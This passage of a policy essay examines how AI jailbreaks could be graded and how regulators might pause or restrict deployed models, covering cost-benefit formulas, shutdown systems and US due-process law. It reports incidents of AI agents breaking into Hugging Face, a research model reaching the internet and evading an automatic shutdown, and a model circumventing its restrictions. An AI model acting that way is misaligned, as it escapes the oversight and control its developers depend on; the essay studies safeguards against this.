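0DIN also gives a technique a higher score if it works on many companies' models. The CJS scale gives a lower score if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each approach makes sense for a different purpose, because a jailbreak that works on many models is a bigger problem for the industry, but switching off one model does less to solve it.

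The scale depends on how much an attacker gained, so it can't be used to grade loss of control. For example, no outside attacker was steering the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The scale also doesn't cover paperwork violations, such as a missing risk report.

It also doesn't account for where a model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A regulator would need to know where a model is running to decide whether to halt every use of it or only some.

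No level on the draft's severity scale requires a halt. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. This could mean adding a filter while the model stays online. The draft also does not specify which level would amount to the "significant risk of catastrophic harm" that could trigger government action under Anthropic's proposed law.

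There is a good argument against automatically pausing deployment after every CJS-3 finding. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS severity scores to set deadlines for repairing software. Resilient Cyber reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has now replaced that rule with a decision method that considers more than severity. A CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. An automatic pause based only on a CJS-3 rating would have the same weakness.

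*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes grading the model instead. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards required at each. Biosafety levels for laboratories already work this way. Officials could then prove a violation by showing that a model lacked the safeguards required at its level, without predicting what an attacker would do with one jailbreak. But the agencies would have only six months to publish the levels, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "inherently difficult" to establish clear thresholds for extreme risk from cyber capabilities.

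### Who should write the scale

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor scoring its own vulnerabilities. The objection has some force here because Anthropic published the draft days after an 18-day shutdown, and the draft's rules, applied to Anthropic's own test results, would have given the finding behind that shutdown the lowest grade.

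In Anthropic's defence, developers see more jailbreaks than anyone else, and no government had published an alternative. Amazon, which reported the flaw in Fable 5, is one of the partners working on the scale. Anthropic calls the draft a first attempt and has asked academics, governments and civil society to criticise it. The rule against lowering a grade also works against developers' interests. It hardly matters who wrote the scale when it is used to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

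Who writes the grading scale matters much more if a grade can lead to a legal halt. An independent grader would help, but would still have to apply Anthropic's definitions. Under those definitions, even a grader with no stake in the company would have to give the June finding a zero if the comparison tests hold up. A scale written only by officials could be biased toward halting, for example by treating a model's capabilities as enough to justify a halt however good its safeguards are.

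Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. The project's other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so developers would have a say but not control.

So far, the work has stayed within the industry. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November. The system is modelled on CVSS and based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, criteria that closely resemble Anthropic's. A common industry scale would at least prevent each company from using its own, but it would not resolve the objection about ownership.

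### Checking the evidence

The grade a violation receives depends on the tests behind it, no matter who writes the scale. In June, every available tester had some stake in the result. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Anthropic wanted its model back online, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. Outside laboratories such as FAR.AI are better placed to run the tests, and FAR.AI has the further advantage of testing rival models under identical conditions.

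A second team should reproduce a reported jailbreak. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single success proves only that the jailbreak is possible. A usable report would include the exact prompts, the model version, and the numbers of attempts and successes. It would also describe how an expert judged whether the output was dangerous.

Results are harder to reproduce on hosted models because the developer can change the safeguards between tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5's scores without its classifiers are for a model the public cannot use, while the version with classifiers keeps changing.

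An evaluator needs to test the model with and without its safeguards, using a saved copy of the safeguards from the date of the finding. Testing without them shows how much harm the model could do if they failed completely, which was the government's main worry in June, while testing with them shows what an attacker can get now. The evaluator would also need the developer's usage logs to find out whether anyone has already used the technique.

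*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and says evaluators should disclose such limits with their results. Publishing test questions can also make results less accurate, because the questions may end up in models' training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. A regulator could have a second laboratory repeat the tests in confidence.

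Some evidence may never reach a tester. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Since July, Anthropic has accepted reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but those reports go to Anthropic itself, which a high severity grade would hurt. A halting procedure would work better if researchers could also send their reports to an independent evaluator.

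Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sometimes justified, because publishing it would raise its discoverability score to the maximum and so make it more serious. Others can still check the technique if the finder gives it to the developer and an evaluator. The evaluator repeats the attack, and the public learns only the grade, the success rate and the method of testing.

Something like this happened informally in June, when Anthropic showed Amazon's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris. Her criticism of the government's response is useful evidence, but Anthropic chose her, so the government could fairly have asked for a reviewer both sides accepted.

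Intelligence reports are harder to check than test results. If officials halt a model's deployment because they believe a foreign spy agency has gained access to it, a laboratory can't confirm the breach by running prompts. Someone with a security clearance, such as a judge or an appointed reviewer, would have to examine the sources. Officials should at least say which parts of their case rely on intelligence and which on tests, so that the developer can respond to the test results.

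### When a halt is worth its cost

Even when strong evidence supports a high severity grade, a halt might not do more good than harm. A simple calculation helps show what that depends on.

Suppose a halt lasts *d* days and costs *C* a day, counting the losses of customers as well as the developer. Without the halt, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that would cause a loss *L*, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The halt would prevent a share *s* of that loss, which saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average. The halt is worth it if the saving is greater than the cost, or:

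*p* > (*C* × *d*) / (*s* × *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The table uses a cost of $20 million a day and a possible loss of $10 billion. Both figures are illustrative and are not estimates for Fable 5 or any other model.

| Length of halt | Cost of halt | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $60 million | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 18 days | $360 million | 0.5 | 7.2% |
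| 18 days | $360 million | 0.05 | 72% |
| 180 days | $3.6 billion | 0.5 | 72% |

The two 18-day halts differ only in how much of the loss they prevent. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, most of them will switch, and the halt might prevent only 5% of the loss. It would then be worth its cost only if a disaster were at least 72% likely. If the halt prevents less than 3.6% of the loss, it costs more than it saves even when the disaster is certain.

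Both sides could accept this formula and still disagree about the halt, because much of the June argument was about different parts of it. Anthropic's comparison tests mainly suggest that *s* was small. Officials who said that no other model reached the level of Mythos were arguing that *L* was large and that attackers who lost access had no equally good alternative.

The formula leaves out several things. It compares a halt with doing nothing, so if a quick repair would prevent most of the same loss, *s* should include only what the halt would add to the repair. The cost per day is unlikely to stay constant, since a customer who waits three days may leave for good after thirty. A halt also takes the model away from people who defend computer systems. If they lose more from this than attackers do, *s* could be negative, meaning that the halt would make a disaster more likely.

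The formula is hard to apply to losses that have no sensible monetary value. Governments put a monetary value on lives when they write safety rules, so the formula could include a cyberattack that killed 50 people. A permanent loss of human control over AI is much harder to value. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any halt, and the formula gives no useful guidance. Lawmakers might do better to set a maximum acceptable probability for such events directly.

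The least reliable input is usually *p*, the chance of a disaster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), by researchers from SaferAI, RAND, Cisco and other organisations, applies quantitative risk modelling to AI-assisted hacking, so officials need not rely on guesswork alone. But with little history to learn from, experts could still reasonably put *p* anywhere from 1% to 20%. Since the break-even point is 7.2%, estimates in that range could justify either halting deployment or continuing it.

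### Who has to prove what

When the evidence could support either answer about whether a violation is serious, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's framework would put it on the agency, Beier and MacCarthy's licensing system would put it on the developer, and OpenAI's half-hour rule for training runs puts it on the staff who want to continue the run.

Developers have most of the information, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on them. But no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous jailbreaks, because nobody can try every prompt. If officials could demand such proof, they could halt any model.

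Sharing the burden of proof would avoid both problems. The agency would first have to present a reproduced finding above a published severity level. The developer would then have to show why the risk was still acceptable, using comparison tests, usage logs or a working fix. In June, this would have required the government to put its evidence in writing before acting. Anthropic would then have had to submit its comparison tests to an evaluator, who could have checked whether the jailbreak exposed anything that other models did not.

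The law must also set a standard of proof. US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Applying that standard directly to the probability of a disaster would be a mistake. Officials would have to show that a catastrophe was more than 50% likely before imposing an 18-day halt, even though that halt is worth its cost at a probability of 7.2%. They could also impose the halt that prevents only 5% of the loss when the risk was 60%, even though that halt isn't worth its cost until the risk reaches 72%.

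A court would do better to ask whether the risk more likely than not exceeds a stated limit. A judge could be fairly confident that the chance of a disaster was above 7% without believing that a disaster was likely. The limit should also depend on how long the halt lasts. In the illustrative figures, a three-day halt is justified at a probability of 1.2% and a six-month halt only at 72%, assuming that each prevents half the loss. A very short halt may prevent less, because the danger returns with the model unless someone has fixed the flaw. Even so, officials could reasonably impose a halt of a few days on weaker evidence, as long as they had to produce stronger evidence to extend it.

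## Choosing between a fix, a restriction, a pause and a ban

Once officials have enough evidence to act against a model, they can give the developer a deadline for a repair and leave the model running, make the developer switch it off for everyone the same day, or choose something in between. O'Brien and colleagues described the intermediate options in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), when very little public work existed on how to respond to danger from a model already in use. They expected developers to choose among these options and combine them. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), places the same measures on a spectrum and stresses that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring.

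### Seven measures

The table lists seven measures for a hosted model, roughly from mildest to strictest. The first and fifth are additions to the 2023 list, because a government would impose them on a developer. The speeds are rough and assume the developer has prepared for a halt.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast | Cost to users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to fix by a date | Nothing until the repair is ready | Days to weeks | Almost none | Attackers can use the flaw until the deadline |
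| Tighter filters | Requests or answers that match a known danger | Hours for a crude filter, weeks for a precise one | Some harmless requests fail | Attackers rephrase their requests |
| Removal of a function | One ability, such as browsing the web or running code | Minutes to hours | Products that rely on the function break | Users rebuild the function with their own software |
| Vetted users only | Use by anyone who is not on an approved list | Minutes with a list, weeks without one | Most people lose the model | Attackers steal or borrow an approved account |
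| Bar on the developer's next releases | New models, but not the current one | At once | New products arrive late | The dangerous model stays in use |
| Pause | All use, for a time | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the model for a time | The danger returns if nobody has fixed the flaw |
| Permanent withdrawal | All use, with no planned return | Minutes to hours | Customers must rebuild on another model | Attackers move to a rival's model |

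Some restrictions only reverse an earlier decision. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent for long stretches. Some people then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for several months while it identifies the culprits, so customers can still use the model, but more slowly. Pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, are exempt from the cap.

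The bar on new releases is hard to place on the scale. It does nothing about the current danger, but it gives the company a strong reason to repair the current model so that it can sell the next one. If the next model has better safeguards, however, the bar keeps customers on the flawed one.

A developer's strictest options are to take a model off the market, cut the power to the computers that run it, or destroy the model and its data. Destruction rarely makes sense as a first step, because it is irreversible and investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. It is more reasonable if keeping the model is dangerous, for example because someone is likely to steal it.

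### The mildest measure that works in time

A proportionality test would require officials to choose the mildest measure that brings the risk under the stated limit in time. They couldn't order a pause if a filter would be enough. But they also couldn't rely on a filter that attackers already know how to evade, or wait three weeks for a perfect repair if an attack is likely within days.

The time condition often calls for two measures in sequence. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which removes the cause. If a user is getting help with a dangerous pathogen, the company can close the account within minutes, but removing the ability from the model may require retraining it and then testing that the repair works and hasn't caused new faults. A strict measure may therefore be justified for the first few days even if a much milder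 one will do afterwards.

They also suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because weak evidence leads only to a measure that most users will hardly notice.

### A worked case

Consider an example with invented numbers. Hospitals use a hosted model to summarise patient records, security teams use it to find flaws in their own networks, and a million other people use it for other purposes. An independent evaluator confirms that a jailbreak makes the model produce working attacks on widely used business software. The developer needs 14 days to build a precise filter. The law allows at most a 2% chance of a serious attack before the filter is ready, and the evaluator estimates that the flaw adds 0.5 percentage points to that chance each day.

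| Measure during the 14 days | Chance of a serious attack | Hospitals | Security teams | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to fix, with no other limit | About 7% | No change | No change | No change |
| Crude filter that blocks most hacking-related requests | About 1.4% | Almost no change | Lose much of the model's value | Almost no change |
| Vetted users only, without the filter | About 0.3% | Keep access | Keep access | Lose the model |

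On its own, the order to fix fails the test. The other two measures pass, but which of them is milder depends on the user. Security teams would much prefer vetted access, because they need the kind of answer that the crude filter blocks. The million other users would prefer the filter. Since many more people would lose the model under vetted access, officials would probably choose the filter.

They could do better by combining the two, applying the filter to the public and exempting vetted security teams. If the exemption adds the same 0.02% a day listed in the table for vetted access, the total over 14 days is about 1.7%, still under the limit. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is similar.

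Now suppose that after three days attackers learn to get past the filter, and the evaluator raises the estimate to 0.4% a day. That comes to about 4.3% over the remaining 11 days, so the filter no longer passes and officials have to move to vetted access. They would need a full pause only if the vetted accounts were unsafe too. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which a company considers keeping approved customers connected but shuts the model down for everyone because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the hospital case, officials would also have to count the harm to patients from a sudden pause, which could be greater than the risk it removes.

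The calculation is only as accurate as the evaluator's daily estimate, and two evaluators could easily differ by a factor of five. Writing the numbers down still helps, because a developer that objects to a pause can then say which number it disputes.

### Anthropic's three remedies

Anthropic suggests three remedies that a government agency could seek after one of the four violations in its framework:

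- fines for deploying models whose risks the developer has not adequately reduced;
- a ban on new releases of covered models, which lasts until the developer has put the violations right;
- limits, "in extreme cases", on who can use the models already in service and what for, "as needed" to reduce catastrophic risks.

Anthropic doesn't say why it keeps the third remedy for extreme cases, but there are good reasons to be careful with it. Nobody depends on a model before its release, but customers may have built products on it afterwards, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow over time. Officials could also do the most damage by misusing this power, and Anthropic says it wants to avoid heavy-handed regulation. The limit also suits Anthropic commercially, because it earns its money from models in use.

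The limit makes sense for three of the four violations, but much less for the fourth, a finding of significant catastrophic risk. A missing report or an unqualified evaluator is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, so a fine or a bar on new releases is usually enough. With the fourth, the danger comes from models people are already using, and only the third remedy can reduce it directly. If such a finding did not count as extreme, the agency could fine the developer and block its next model, but the dangerous one would stay online.

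Lawmakers could solve this by tying each remedy to the kind of violation. After a finding of significant risk, the agency could seek limits on the deployed model, and the proportionality test would determine how strict they could be. Anthropic's phrase "as needed" already suggests this approach.

### What a developer has to prepare

Developers need to prepare most of these measures before an emergency. In a submission to NIST, O'Brien's institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked the agency to recommend that developers of powerful general-purpose models keep incident response plans. It also wanted thresholds for incidents (IAPS, 2024). Companies have since made some progress on this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting deployment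 and development.

Companies have published less about how they would carry out a halt. Guidelight AI Standards graded five of them on their public plans for containing a model that acts against its maker, according to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*. OpenAI scored highest with only 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The grades measure disclosure, so a company may have a better plan than its grade suggests. One lawyer pointed out that a company that breaks a very specific promise can face a deceptive-marketing claim. A developer could avoid that problem by giving the details to a regulator in confidence.

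The most basic requirement is a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how this works. Monitoring software or staff identify the job, and Control Room marks it as stopped. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions.

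If Control Room crashes or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this "failing closed". It suits a research cluster, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and computing power. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals rely on, because a fault in the stop system would cut them off even if nothing was wrong with the model.

OpenAI serves customers from a separate, more centralised system with its own take-down measures, so we cannot infer from the 35 seconds how fast the company could switch off ChatGPT. Agents may also need a different kind of stop. In an abstract for a NIST (2026) session on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment must restrict what an agent is authorised to do, whereas older plans would disconnect part of a network. For example, an agent with passwords to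 a customer's database may be able to reach it from several places, so the customer has to cancel the passwords.

Someone also needs the authority to halt the model. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to pause the line. In another of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down without waiting for permission, as the company's plan allows.

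Customers need something to fall back on, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. An older model is the easiest substitute, but it may have the same flaw. In the hijacking scenario, the company won't bring back an earlier model until it has tested it for the same behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues propose writing fallback plans into contracts with customers whose work affects safety. They also propose exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid breaking its contracts.

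A developer also has to know which companies run copies of its model and agree with them in advance on how to tell them to stop. In June, Amazon notified its customers about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order. Some of that time was spent arguing with officials and deciding what to do, but a prepared instruction would at least remove the need to work out the details with each cloud company.

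Finally, the developer has to tell its users. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it first contact safety-critical customers and explain their alternatives, then contact other businesses. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. To do this, the developer needs a record of how each customer uses the model. It sometimes has to delay public notice, because an attacker who learns they have been detected may disappear before anyone identifies them.

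### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026, which gives some idea of what a company can do when it is willing. Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its August account. It then restored the jobs one at a time as each met new security requirements.

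The two-week stop in August covered reinforcement learning for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards. The new monitoring also required roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

In a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the pause began after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued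 for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the half-hour rule that OpenAI had announced in August applied, its staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI published its account of Control Room in November. A developer that relies on such a system should regularly test it on live jobs.

None of these pauses withdrew a model from the market. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but customers did not yet depend on that model. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop costly research for days or weeks and survive commercially, but weak evidence that it would voluntarily withdraw a product that millions of people pay for.

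### Published weights

Most of the seven measures fail once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". A regulator could still fine the developer, block its next release, or order cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. An order to cloud companies would affect people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but not a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

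The proportionality test therefore leads to a different result for these models. If no measure after release can bring the risk under the limit, a prohibition before release may be the mildest measure that works. A regulator could ask the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service at first, which would let people use it while keeping a halt possible.

Published weights can also create a reason to halt someone else's model. In the scenario that ends with the full shutdown, attackers use a leaked model to develop prompts that defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. The second company has broken no rule, but its model has become more dangerous. To allow a halt in this case, a procedure would have to cover findings of risk as well as misconduct.

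### Internal use

A developer can pause internal use quickly and without upsetting customers. When OpenAI's staff saw a long-running model getting around its restrictions, the company suspended staff access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole session, because each step may look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only cases that the company judged low severity. In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access.

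OpenAI made every decision in that process itself. An agency that ordered an internal pause would have trouble checking whether staff had complied, because no customer would notice if they hadn't. A central record of research jobs, like the one Control Room keeps, could help if inspectors had access to it. Anthropic's third remedy also may not apply. Anthropic wants risk reports to consider internal deployment "as appropriate", but its remedy mentions only "already-deployed models", and a developer could argue that this means models released to customers.

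An internal pause does not have to cover all work equally. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August, it prioritized safety and alignment work. A regulator could similarly let staff use the model in isolation to repair it, but not for ordinary office work or for building new models.

### Orders that sort users by nationality

Developers can restrict a model by place fairly easily, as OpenAI once did when it blocked users in Italy. They can estimate a user's location from an internet address, although people can disguise it. They can't use the address to determine citizenship, so a restriction by citizenship that relied on it would misclassify a Canadian in Chicago and an American in Toronto.

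To enforce a nationality rule, a developer would have to check identity documents for every user, including citizens, whom the order does not restrict. These checks would still miss people who use the model through another company's product. O'Brien and colleagues note that these second-order users are harder to identify, and that a developer would need its business customers to check identities and share the data.

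Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether a user is dangerous. A foreign spy could use an American's account, while nearly all the foreign users whom the June order cut off had nothing to do with military intelligence. When a developer cannot carry out a restriction, it has to impose a stricter one, as Anthropic did in June. Officials applying the proportionality test would therefore first have to find out which groups the developer can tell apart.

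## Notice, hearing and appeal for the developer

Officials need the developer to tell them which users it can distinguish, how long a repair would take and which customers a sudden cutoff would endanger. Hearing the developer before a halt therefore helps the government choose the right measure, and it is also fair to the company.

When the US government takes away something valuable, courts generally look for notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI rules might face. For a halt, that means giving the developer written reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to respond or fix the problem, a decision by someone other than the accuser, and prompt review.

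### From notice to review

A useful notice tells the developer which rule or limit its model has broken, what facts support that finding, and what measure the agency proposes. It has to arrive before the measure or with it, because officials who write their reasons afterwards may be looking for excuses. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum. Officials wrote it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

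Customers need notice too. In June, the public first heard of the order from Anthropic, not the government. The Cato Institute criticised this because the decision could deny millions of people a tool they used.

The developer then needs the evidence. For a jailbreak, this means the exact prompts and the model's answers, since engineers can't reproduce or repair a flaw from a verbal description. Some evidence may be classified, as it was in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A jailbreak report by Amazon's researchers would probably be unclassified.

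Once it has the evidence, the developer can dispute the finding, show that it has fixed the flaw, or propose a milder measure that would work in time.

Someone outside the team that built the case should then decide, because officials who have spent days assembling a case are likely to miss its weaknesses. CAISI could test the model and an official outside CAISI could make the decision, which would take little extra effort. The Constitution does not require this separation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then rule on the charges itself.

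Review has to come early enough to shorten a mistaken halt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after tests found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side. Anthropic's 18 days offline raise the same problem.

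### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

How much procedure the Constitution demands varies from case to case. Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man named George Eldridge argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. They weigh:

- how important the private interest is;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
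- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost, mainly because disability decisions relied on written medical reports. The Court thought these fairly reliable and doubted that an oral hearing would add much.

A developer's private interest grows sharply when it releases a model. Mark and Scher point to *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university declined to renew it, because he had hoped to stay but was not entitled to. A developer that is still planning a model is in a similar position, whereas one with paying customers has contracts and revenue to lose. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins and to make any licence expire unless the developer renews it.

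In an export case, the government would argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, a principle the Supreme Court accepted in 1904. That argument is weaker if using a hosted model is not an export.

Customers probably have no right to a hearing of their own, even if they lose more than the developer does. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and the Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relies on a model would be in much the same position. Lawmakers who want hospitals to have a say would have to write that into the statute.

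The risk of a mistake depends on the kind of evidence. A dispute over a jailbreak is rather like Eldridge's case, since both sides can exchange test results in writing. An oral hearing might add little, but giving the developer the prompts and having an evaluator repeat the test could expose a serious error within a day or so. Written evidence is less reliable when the case depends on whether a company lied or on the word of a secret source.

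For the government, the main drawback of a hearing is the danger while it lasts. Suppose, as in the hospital example, that a flaw adds half a percentage point a day to the chance of a serious attack and the legal limit is 2%. A two-day hearing would add about one point, which is half the limit, and a ten-day hearing would add about five, which is well over it. The developer could have a short hearing before the halt, but a long one would have to take place after the halt or while a temporary filter is in place.

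In August, the California court applied this reasoning to the Pentagon's label. It found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest, that the risk of a mistake was serious, and that officials had shown no urgency to justify skipping a hearing. The ruling helps developers but does not settle the June dispute. The Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic over contract terms for months, whereas Commerce was responding to a day-old report about a product the public was using.

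### When the government may act first

Courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing if waiting would be dangerous. Federal mine inspectors, for example, can order an immediate stop to surface mining that endangers the public. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and officials had to answer within five days.

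Congress wrote a similar balance into 5 U.S.C. 558(c), which covers licences generally. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing what facts may justify doing so and give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

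US developers don't need a licence to deploy a model, so section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't protect them today. It would if Congress adopted the licensing system that Beier and MacCarthy propose, unless the new law provided otherwise. Licensing would make it harder to launch a model but would give the developer a clearer right to be heard before losing the licence. The safety exception would still let officials skip the warning in an emergency, and they might be tempted to treat every jailbreak as one.

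### How far export orders escape review

Companies usually challenge federal orders under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. It allows a court to set aside an order that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Congress has largely barred such challenges to export controls. 50 U.S.C. 4821 (*Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts the Commerce Department's export control functions from the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and licences, including section 558, and from its sections on judicial review.

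The exemption has two exceptions, which restore formal hearings when Commerce imposes penalties, including for breaches of the anti-boycott rules. If Commerce had tried to fine Anthropic for disobeying the June order, the company could therefore have demanded a hearing first, but it had no such right under the statute before the order itself, which took both models offline.

Exporters have at times had more protection. The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that exempted Commerce from APA review, according to a National Academies Press volume. ACUS, a federal advisory body on agency procedure, adopted a recommendation on the subject, *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). While the 1979 Act was lapsed, presidents kept the controls in force under an emergency powers law that has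 no such exemption, and the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, looked to the APA for judicial review. Congress restored the exemption in the 2018 law that Lutnick used.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims when a statute bars review, because they require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has excluded such claims. In *Ralls*, the statute barred review of the president's decision, but the court still heard the due process claim. A developer could also argue that officials punished it for its opinions, as Anthropic did when it won its First Amendment claim over the Pentagon's label.

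A claim of unequal treatment is less promising. Mark and Scher discuss *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip of land, though it required only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one". But the government wins such a case if it has any rational reason for the different treatment. A judge would probably accept officials' view that no other model matched Mythos, without deciding whether that view was correct.

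A developer can also claim that an order is *ultra vires*, meaning that the agency had no legal power to make it. The D.C. Circuit heard such a claim against Commerce in *Dart v. United States* (1988), despite the exemption in the 1979 Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the grounds for these claims in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), requiring the challenger to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" because they rarely succeed.

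The exemption therefore weakens the best argument against the June order. Under ordinary APA review, a developer could win by persuading a judge that, on the best reading of the law, using a hosted model is not an export. To win an *ultra vires* claim, it would have to show that Commerce came close to defying Congress, and Commerce's reading probably does not go that far. If Congress wants courts to check future orders like this one, it will have to amend section 4821 or write a separate law for AI models.

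### The FDA's clinical hold

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a dangerous trial of a new drug at short notice. Under 21 C.F.R. 312.42, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one in progress. Most of the grounds for a hold have a close equivalent for AI models.

| Ground for a clinical hold | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury | An evaluator finds that the deployed model poses a significant catastrophic risk |
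| The doctors running the trial are not qualified | The evaluator is not qualified |
| The brochure for those doctors is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete | The system card is misleading or leaves out important test results |
| The company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk | The developer has not published a risk report, or gave the evaluator too little access |
| In later-stage trials, the plan clearly cannot meet its stated aims | The developer's safety test could not have detected the danger it was meant to measure |

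Unlike the agency in Anthropic's framework, the FDA can act on misleading documents without separate proof of harm.

Before imposing a hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, with a brief explanation. The head of the responsible division makes or delegates the decision, and must send a full written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days.

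The company can then correct the deficiency or argue that the trial is safe to continue. Once the company has sent a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold and give written reasons. If the FDA misses this deadline, the trial stays on hold. A company that disagrees with the FDA's decision can ask the agency to reconsider.

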